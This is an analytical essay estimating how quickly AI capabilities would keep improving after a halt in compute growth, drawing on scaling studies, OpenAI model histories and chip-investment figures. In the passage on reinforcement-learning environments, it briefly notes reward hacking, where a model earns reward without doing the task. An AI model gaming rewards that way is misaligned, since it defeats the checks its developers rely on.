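In the discussion below the essay, a critic listed many techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the MIT group hadn't tested. The critic estimated that one of them, a training method called Muon, gives about a 2x gain on its own. A member of the MIT group replied that their paper, like Ho's, covers innovations only up to mid-2023.

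The same critic pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two open model families from 2023 on one benchmark while using roughly a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model's performance comes from good methods or good data, even when a description of the model has been published.

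Another objection is that any measure of efficiency should include reinforcement learning, because it lets a small model do what only a larger one could do before. This is a serious problem for studies based on loss, which is calculated on a fixed collection of text. A model can become much better at mathematics or programming without predicting that text much better. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so most of its benefit doesn't show up in loss. Loss also understates the benefit of better training data, since developers choose that data to improve performance on the tasks people care about.

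Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their benchmark scores. Switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and switching to the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Doing both cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44, so these improvements overlap too.

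This experiment is the most direct measurement of progress at fixed compute, because each comparison used the same small amount of compute for old and new methods. But the largest runs used only 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of a run of 10^26. Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the data sets were also selected from the same crawl of the web, and developers can't keep improving a fixed collection forever. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data, material written by experts and all reinforcement learning, which are probably some of the main sources of recent progress.

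It isn't clear how far reinforcement learning depends on scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) suggests that it began to work when language models became good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves. A weaker model fails every time, receives no reward and learns nothing. If scale matters only for reaching that threshold, laboratories have already passed it and would keep the benefit if compute growth stopped. Forethought thinks the gains probably also grow with model size, because small models stop improving at a lower level. In that case, part of the benefit would stop when training compute stopped growing.

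Recent experience counts against the view that progress needs ever larger training runs. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leading models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But laboratories were still adding chips for experiments, and they had just discovered how to train models to reason, which Epoch AI estimates was worth about 10x on some benchmarks. So the period resembles a pause in the growth of training compute much more than a halt in all compute growth.

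A halt would also give engineers time to make better use of the chips they have. Large training runs in 2024 achieved between 38% and 55% of peak speed, according to figures quoted in the discussion of Byrnes's essay. If a laboratory with stable hardware raised its share from 40% to 55%, it would get a one-time gain in training compute about equal to three months of growth at the rate before the halt.

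### Developers with fewer chips

Companies with limited compute are the closest thing to a natural experiment. DeepSeek built a competitive model with far fewer chip-hours than Meta used. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the frontier. The gap might be much larger if compute were decisive.

At the working rates, effective compute grows 10.5x a year, or about 2.2x in four months. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good methods should trail by about a year. To trail by only four months, it has to make up a factor of four to five. Better algorithms could do that, but so could distillation and copied methods. Epoch AI suspects that distillation partly explains how quickly DeepSeek caught up with o1, though its newsletter also links to Nathan Lambert's argument that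 Chinese laboratories' progress isn't all copying.

Even if these companies copied nothing from the leaders, a steady gap would be weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because they differ from the leaders mainly in how much compute they have. If their compute grows as fast as the leaders', they will stay a fixed distance behind even if every improvement requires more compute.

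The evidence from these companies therefore supports only the claim that a given level of capability doesn't require the largest stock of chips. It doesn't show how fast the frontier would move in the first year after everyone stopped adding chips.

### The first year after a halt

The other estimates can be turned into rough figures for that year. Let a be the growth rate of algorithms and c the growth rate of training compute, both on a logarithmic scale, and let s be the share of measured algorithmic progress that comes from making training runs larger. When training compute stops growing, the share of the old pace that remains is

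(1 − s) × a / (a + c)

This is 47% at the working rates if none of the algorithmic gain depends on scale. It is 23% if half of the gain came from larger runs, as in Forethought's calculation. The last column of the table also includes the gradual slowing of research, with λ at 0.4 and experiment compute that had been growing 3x a year.

| Evidence used | Share of the old pace on the first day | Average over the first year |
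|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of leading models (0.3 of 0.55 units a year) | 54% | 45% |
| Loss, 3x a year, no dependence on scale | 47% | 39% |
| Small models with newer data and designs, 1.57x a year | 26% | 22% |
| Loss, 3x a year, half of it from larger runs | 23% | 19% |
| Core learning algorithms alone, 1.3x a year | 17% | 14% |

The bottom row is almost certainly too low for a modern laboratory, because it leaves out data and reinforcement learning. The top row is the most relevant to current models, but it may be too high, since it includes any scale-dependent gains as if they would continue. The most reasonable estimate seems to be a first-year pace between a fifth and two-fifths of the old pace, with a real chance of a faster one if reinforcement learning and better data don't depend much on scale.

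A backlog that let a laboratory keep making its training runs larger would postpone the first-day losses, including the loss of scale-dependent gains.

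## How long laboratories take to use larger training runs well

A laboratory has a backlog only if something other than a shortage of chips limits its models. The best-documented example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after about two years of work. Less than seven weeks later, the company told developers that it would withdraw the model. Some people concluded that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile, while others thought OpenAI hadn't yet learned how to use one that large.

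### What goes wrong in a larger run

Training a large model is one calculation split across many chips. Usually all of them have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single failed chip stops the rest. Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, and a restart takes ten minutes. A cluster of 25,000 chips would then run for about two hours between failures and lose 8% of its time to restarts, while a cluster of 100,000 would run for half an hour and lose 25%.

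Three members of the GPT-4.5 team described such problems on a company podcast in 2025. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, automated notes on the episode, they said that failure rates are high when a new generation of hardware is first used and drop later in the run. No single cluster had enough chips. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from the podcast, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the run had to span several clusters and that the software used for GPT-4 would have needed changes to handle it. He listed better fault tolerance first among the things OpenAI would need for another tenfold increase.

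Some faults are much harder to find than a failed chip. During the GPT-4.5 run, the program crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to ignore. When the team voted on the likely cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was an error in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a public software library, in code that most users never run. Correcting it also fixed several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

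The optimisation itself can also fail. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Steps that are too large can suddenly make the model worse, and steps that are too small waste compute. Researchers can try hundreds of combinations of step size and other such settings, called hyperparameters, on a small model but hardly any on the largest, so they have to extrapolate. Before GPT-4.5, OpenAI did several very large trial runs and checked whether each planned improvement still helped as scale increased. Parts of the design still scaled differently than the team expected. The team also couldn't reliably tell from watching the run whether something was wrong, because about half of the alarming signs turned out to be harmless.

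Training ran much faster after the team fixed the worst problems. One member recalled that the estimated time to finish fell from perhaps two years to something manageable.

Engineers have to redo some of this work at every scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers fix the problem. Until then, the company loses a third of its training compute, or about four months of growth at 3.5x a year.

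Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks with a way to check the result. Redwood Research points out that environments have to differ enough from one another to teach the model something. OpenAI could easily generate any number of grade-school maths problems, but one more would be worthless. Building useful environments takes people or capable AI systems, and a faulty check can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task. Experiments on larger models also take longer, because these models are slower to run through the environments.

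Not all of this adds to the delay between getting chips and using them. The GPT-4.5 team began preparing about a year before the run started, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming. What a laboratory learns while it waits for chips adds no delay once they arrive. Only problems that appear on the new hardware, or take longer to solve than the hardware takes to build, create a backlog.

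### Why a scaling law stayed wrong for two years

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. The trade-off follows from an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5, applies this formula to unconfirmed reports that GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. The result is about 2 × 10^25 operations. The same compute could have trained a model half as large on twice as much text.

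Kaplan's rule favoured larger models too strongly, and DeepMind corrected it only in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3.7-fold gain for 2023's models, which equals about a year of growth in training compute.

Byrnes suggests two likely reasons for the delay. First, the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. Second, finding it was expensive. To learn the best split between model size and training data for a given amount of compute, researchers have to train several models of different sizes, each with the full amount. A laboratory can't do this at its largest scale if it can barely afford one run there.

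If the first reason mattered more, two years overstates the delay, because for part of that time there was almost nothing to gain. The second reason normally matters less as compute grows, since the largest run of one year is a medium-sized run two years later. If compute grows 3.5x a year, a laboratory can then do 12 runs of the old size for the price of one at the new frontier. After a halt, the largest runs would stay expensive to repeat, and mistakes that show up only at that scale might take longer to find.

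### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet".

GPT-4.5 had a cool reception. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that its capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors. In OpenAI's launch video, it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had used GPT-4.5 for a few days before the launch. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes him as saying that "everything is a little bit better", though not in ways that were easy to point to.

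GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported at launch that the company was still deciding whether to keep offering the model to developers. In April, OpenAI told developers it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14, four and a half months after its release, and recommended the newer GPT-4.1 instead, according to *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on its developer forum.

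GPT-5 came out that August. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop it.

In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, OpenAI spends $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, the same $2 million of post-training could have reached the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining. This would have cut the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million.

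These methods would presumably have improved a model of GPT-4.5's size too, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and post-training data to apply them at that scale. OpenAI was under pressure to release something, because Anthropic's models were better at programming and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. So it applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model.

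### Weak returns, or scale not yet mastered

If larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models much, compute that a laboratory couldn't yet use for them would hardly count as a backlog. Two very large models from early 2025, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, provide some evidence that they had. Greenblatt wrote in May 2025 that neither seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. The GPT-4.5 team said that a shortage of compute had mostly limited research up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 they had become "much more data bound".

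Neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 3 was a clean test, however. OpenAI had probably done little effective reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5. Greenblatt suspected that xAI's methods were worse than those of the leading laboratories, and Grok 3 seemed smaller than the best size for its compute. Its successor, Grok 4, was not markedly better than the smaller GPT-5, and Transformer reports that some people in the industry blamed missing algorithmic improvements.

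OpenAI denied that returns had fallen. On the day GPT-4.5 launched, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that "we are seeing the same returns" as at earlier scales. He said that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. Chen had a product to promote, but *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as this trend predicts.

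A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a weakness in this check. Post-training has improved since those models came out, and companies may have aimed it at the same benchmarks the check uses. GPT-4.5's scores could therefore be on trend even if its pretraining had fallen short.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from comparing it with GPT-4o. At the working rate of 3x a year, two years of algorithmic progress are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, almost as much as the actual tenfold increase. Smaller models had already delivered the algorithmic gain by the time GPT-4.5 came out, so users who had switched to GPT-4o saw only the gain from the added compute.

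Pretraining still seems to improve newer models. A few months after his first assessment, Greenblatt wrote that some of Claude Opus 4's improvement seemed to come from a newly pretrained model, though he wasn't sure whether the cause was scale, algorithms or data. In 2026 he expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the improvement in two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes his speculation that Mythos used around 10^27 operations, which would be 40 to 50 times GPT-4's estimated pretraining compute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, Spud became GPT-5.5, the first base model OpenAI had retrained from scratch since GPT-4.5.

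Laboratories went back to pretraining once they had better post-training to combine with it, which makes it hard to believe that returns to pretraining had collapsed in early 2025. This doesn't show how large the returns are, because nobody outside these companies can separate the effect of a larger run from the effect of better data.

The switch to post-training was also bound to be temporary. Until late 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, a laboratory would need a much larger total budget to keep growing post-training so quickly, and a bigger base model becomes attractive again.

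### Hardware for serving the finished model

A company can also train a model that it can't afford to offer to the public. To produce text, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. If the model is too large for one machine, the company can spread it over several in a chain, but each additional machine slows the answer.

Nesov estimates that a model making full use of the 100,000 H100 chips in 2024's largest training runs has roughly 7 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, about half of which is needed for data from users' conversations, so the model needs about 12 servers. He estimates that reading the memory alone takes around 130 milliseconds for each pass through this chain of servers, more than three times his limit for a reasonably fast product. A single rack of Nvidia's newer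 GB200 chips has 14 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model, and a pass takes at most 24 milliseconds.

Nesov concludes that companies could serve models of this size widely only on hardware that would be in place by 2026. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were probably the first models to combine this scale with the full benefit of reinforcement learning. Google and Anthropic don't depend on Nvidia alone, which may be why they released such models before OpenAI.

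GPT-5.5 fits the argument. Nesov thinks it is about the same size as GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so this is a guess based mostly on price. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, a fifteenth and a fifth of GPT-4.5's prices. NVIDIA says that GPT-5.5 runs on GB200 racks, which by the company's own figures can cut the cost per token 35-fold compared with the previous generation.

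Serving hardware probably delays products more than research. A laboratory can keep a large model for its own use, or distil it into a smaller one that customers can afford. But it would struggle to do much reinforcement learning on a slow model, because each attempt at a task requires generating a lot of text.

### From new chips to routine use

GPT-5.5 is the most clearly dated example of how quickly a laboratory can put new hardware to use. OpenAI trained it on GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas, according to the company's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. The first racks arrived in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early training work on them a month later, according to its *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*. Epoch AI, which tracks the site with satellite images and company statements, estimates that the first building was fully operational around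 September 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported the release on April 23, 2026.

The table compares this with two earlier OpenAI models. Entries marked "est." are outside estimates or inferences from other dates.

| Model | Cluster ready | Training run | Release | Models of this scale in routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By December 2022 at the latest (est.) | 90–100 days on about 25,000 A100 chips (est.) | March 2023 | From 2023 (est.) |
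| GPT-4.5 | During 2024 (est.) | Began about a year into a project that started around early 2023 (est.) | February 2025 | Late 2025 to April 2026 (est.) |
| GPT-5.5 | First racks June 2025, first building September 2025 (est.) | Finished by early 2026 (est.) | April 2026 | From April 2026 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about seven months after the first building at Abilene was fully operational and ten months after the first racks arrived, which is much less than two years. This may be misleadingly short, because Nesov believes that OpenAI used Abilene for the reinforcement learning and may have done the pretraining on older chips elsewhere. In that case, the seven to ten months measure only how long OpenAI took to use new hardware for post-training.

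GPT-4.5 suggests a longer lag. If GPT-5.5 is about the same size, OpenAI took 14 months from releasing its first model of that scale to releasing one it could offer to all its paying customers. Counting from the training run in 2024, the lag is closer to two years. But OpenAI changed to reasoning models in the middle of this period, which gave it a cheaper way to improve. A laboratory without that alternative would have had more reason to finish work on its largest model.

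### The size of the backlog

A lag in mastering larger runs corresponds to a quantity of unused compute. If a laboratory's training compute could grow 3.5x a year, then

backlog = 3.5^(lag in years)

If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a laboratory that is 1.5 years behind its compute has a backlog of 3.5^1.5, or about 6.5, meaning that it has enough chips for a training run about 6.5 times as large as any it can use well. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the laboratory can keep enlarging its runs at the old pace until the middle of 2030.

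Algorithmic progress would start to slow immediately. With λ at 0.4 and the growth rates used earlier for the two-year backlog, overall progress would be at 81% of its old pace just before the backlog ran out and 28% just after.

The dates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 give a range of possible backlogs.

| Lag | Backlog | Where the lag comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.1x | First full building at Abilene to the release of GPT-5.5 |
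| 10 months | 2.8x | First racks at Abilene to the release of GPT-5.5 |
| 14 months | 4.3x | Release of GPT-4.5 to the release of GPT-5.5 |
| 18 months | 6.5x | The example above |
| 24 months | 12x | Training of GPT-4.5 to the release of GPT-5.5 |

Greenblatt's guess of two to three years requires a backlog at least as large as those at the bottom of this table. The top rows seem more typical of a laboratory that already knows how to use its hardware. If training Mythos took about 10^27 operations, it was roughly on Epoch AI's long-run trend for training compute, so by 2026 at least one laboratory had little catching up left to do.

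Even a laboratory that is 18 months behind may not be able to use all of a 6.5-fold backlog, because its chips are already in use. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations in 2025 would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them for customers and experiments. In 2024 OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs. A run 6.5 times larger would raise that share to around 65% and leave 35% for everything else, down from 90%. With λ at 0.4, algorithmic research would immediately slow by about 30%, so a laboratory would probably choose a much smaller increase.

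Extra compute also helps less without extra data. Nesov assumes that there are about 200 trillion tokens of distinct text and other material suitable for pretraining. He calculates that a run using 2028's compute would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, so the laboratory would have to repeat its data and train a larger model than it otherwise would. Better use of data could shrink the shortfall. The GPT-4.5 team expected a series of 10% or 20% improvements in data efficiency, now that researchers had started to look for them.

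The reason for the backlog matters too. If engineers are still debugging a large cluster, they can continue after a halt. But if a laboratory needs newer chips to serve a model at a reasonable price, and the halt stops them from arriving, it would have to distil the model or charge much more for it.

Stable hardware would have the opposite effect. Byrnes guesses that a long series of small optimisations might still make a setup about three times as efficient many months after a team starts using it. That gain equals ten or eleven months of growth in training compute.

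The backlog also depends on when the halt comes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* estimates that only two buildings at Abilene, with about 200 megawatts of computing equipment, were running the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By late July 2026 the site had 824 megawatts. A halt that summer would have left OpenAI with a site about four times as large as it was at GPT-5.5's release, and OpenAI would have needed several months of work before its models made full use of it.

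## How long a cut in investment takes to slow the growth of research compute

A cut in investment slows a laboratory's research only after a delay, because chips ordered a year earlier keep arriving and the laboratory can rent others that less determined companies were using. The length of the delay depends on why investment fell.

### Growth in late 2026

The computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling about every nine months. It grew faster in 2023, at roughly 6x a year, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but the slowing isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

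The leading laboratories are increasing their compute spending faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

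Much of the money for data centres comes from five companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, the five were on course to be spending more by the third quarter than their operations brought in. Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

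OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company projected $121 billion in compute spending by 2028. If that is the figure for 2028 alone, spending would grow about 1.6x a year after 2026. If chips also provide 1.4x as much computing power per dollar each year, compute would grow about 2.2x a year. OpenAI's forecast of its power capacity points to a milder slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) infers from it a capacity of perhaps 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which would mean growth of 2.5x a year, down from 3x. Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on an older set of such plans.

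### Why growth will probably slow

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160x, or 3.55x a year. Nesov gets this figure in *Slowdown After 2028* by comparing the roughly 24,000 chips behind GPT-4 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Gains in computing power per dollar account for only about 1.4x a year. The rest came from bigger budgets, as the cost of a leading system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or 2.35x a year.

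If costs keep rising at that pace, a leading system will cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure equals the largest cloud companies' projected capital spending in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, so $770 billion would buy about 20 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

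Nesov calculates that training systems could grow 2,000x between 2022 and 2028. If budgets then stayed flat and systems grew only 1.4x a year, growing another 2,000x would take 22 years.

He makes this conditional on AI not having become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and it is unclear from the revenue figures whether it will. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, but its quarterly growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

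The 1.4x may also be too low, especially at first. Greenblatt replied to Nesov that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear at some point, making data centres that use its chips 30–60% cheaper. If they were 60% cheaper, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as much compute, equal to about nine months of growth at 3.5x a year. Another participant, who started from chip production instead of budgets, expected production to grow 1.3x a year after a slowdown and chips to improve 1.2x a year, for a total of 1.56x. Over ten years, that rate gives about three times as much compute as Nesov's, but it is still far below 3.55x a year.

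Chip supply may limit the growth of compute before money does. Greenblatt expected chip factories to reach the limits of their capacity around 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, were scarce in 2025. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Power is another constraint. In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic warned of late power connections and possible shortages of chips and data centre equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

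Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. In 2022 CSET warned that one "may have already begun" because training was expensive, chips were scarce and coordinating large numbers of processors was difficult. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, or about 5.3x growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has since grown 4–5x a year. CSET was right that the old rate wouldn't last, but growth has slowed only slightly.

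Companies dealt with CSET's three problems mainly by spending more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading systems rose 1.9x a year and their power needs 2.0x. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Nesov argues that spending more can't work as a solution for much longer. The CSET report is a reason to distrust any exact date for the slowdown, including Nesov's.

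### From an order to a working chip

Epoch AI expected in 2025 that growth would slow even without a funding crisis, because larger orders take longer to fill.

| What the laboratory needs | Size of its investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
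| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If each expansion takes longer, they wait longer to decide on the next one, and the delays add up. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the value was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would reach that size around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year.

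Since then, companies have been less cautious than this argument assumes. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), although the company's revenue in the previous quarter was only about $17 billion. Lenders have also been willing to provide money in advance: Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The physical lead times still apply, but investors don't always wait for one data centre to open before they fund another.

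A spending freeze also takes effect gradually after the last of the earlier orders has arrived. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5x last year, from 40 units to 100, so 60 of the units are new. If spending on chips stays the same and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the world adds 84 units this year and the stock grows 1.84x, to 184. In the next two years it grows 1.64x and 1.55x, ignoring chips that wear out. In the long run, annual growth approaches Nesov's 1.4x. A laboratory that rents its chips on a fixed budget might reach that rate sooner, depending on how quickly rents fall.

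If companies stop buying chips altogether, the stock stays at 100 units from the day the last order arrives.

### Taking chips from other users

An AI lab's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as the lab can take over chips from other companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta owned about a third, and used much of it for purposes such as ad selection and cloud rental. Most of the rest went to smaller AI companies and other uses.

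A laboratory with enough money can bid for these chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The deal required no new chips, although in this case the computing power came from another leading laboratory.

Suppose the three laboratories hold a quarter of the world's stock of compute when its growth falls to 1.84x in the first year and 1.64x in the second, as in the example above. If their own compute keeps growing 3.5x a year, they would hold 48% of the stock after one year and all of it after two. Google and Meta would be very unlikely to give up the chips that run their main businesses, so the laboratories' compute could probably keep growing at the old pace for a year, perhaps slightly longer.

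The leading laboratories will have less room to increase their share of the world's AI compute by the time a slowdown comes. Epoch AI describes two laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's stock and grow a third faster than the world. They double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. If growth in the world's stock slowed only in 2029, the laboratories might already have most of the share they could get. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the world's AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

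Laboratories can also move chips from serving users to research, but Anthropic would gain little by doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped serving users entirely, it would lose its revenue and could increase the compute for these purposes only about 1.5x, which equals four months of growth at 3.5x a year.

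Training compute can keep growing fast for longer than research compute as a whole, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute. Epoch AI relied on this when it estimated in 2025 that laboratories could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years. Part of that time has now passed. If a laboratory's total compute grows 2.5x a year, training has to double its share every year to grow 5x, for example from 10% to 20% and then 40%. If the extra chips come from experiments, research compute as a whole doesn't grow any faster.

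### When customers take chips from research

Chips can also move the other way. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, even though supply was growing 3–4x a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

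Serving customers is also profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving them and received $16.3 billion in revenue, or almost $7 for each dollar spent. When customers want more than the company can supply, every chip it keeps for research reduces its sales.

The conflict between serving users and doing research is mild while total compute grows quickly and becomes severe when growth slows. Suppose a laboratory uses a third of its compute for users and two-thirds for research, and user demand triples in a year. If total compute grows 3.5x, research compute can grow 3.75x. If total compute grows only 1.4x, research compute has to shrink by 40%. With the same 1.4x growth, research compute could grow only 10% even if demand doubled instead of tripling. Research would then slow before growth in total compute had nearly stopped.

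Anthropic hasn't yet made that choice. The share of its compute spending that goes to training, research and internal use rose from about half in the first half of 2025 to two-thirds a year later, while revenue grew 14-fold. More efficient serving can also reduce the need for such a choice. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold. But these figures come from a period of rapid growth, when a company could expand research and sales together.

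### A funding collapse, a supply limit and a legal cap

These figures give rough estimates of how long research compute could keep growing at something like its old pace after three different events.

| Cause of the slowdown | What keeps research compute growing | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Investors stop funding new orders | Chips already on order, and lower rents | About a year, at a reduced pace |
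| Factories or power plants can't keep up | A larger share of the world's chips | A year or slightly more, if the share is still low |
| A law limits compute in use | Chips moved from users to research | Up to four months |

After a funding collapse, the growth of compute would depend mostly on the orders that remain. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12–18 months in advance, and $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. It was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so these commitments alone would raise its spending roughly 1.8x, compared with the recent 4x. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a total of $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027.

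Some of these orders could disappear. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the chips. But from early 2027, either side can end the contract with SpaceX's AI business, which now includes xAI, on 90 days' notice. At full delivery, that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Anthropic could therefore lose a large part of its supply within a few months.

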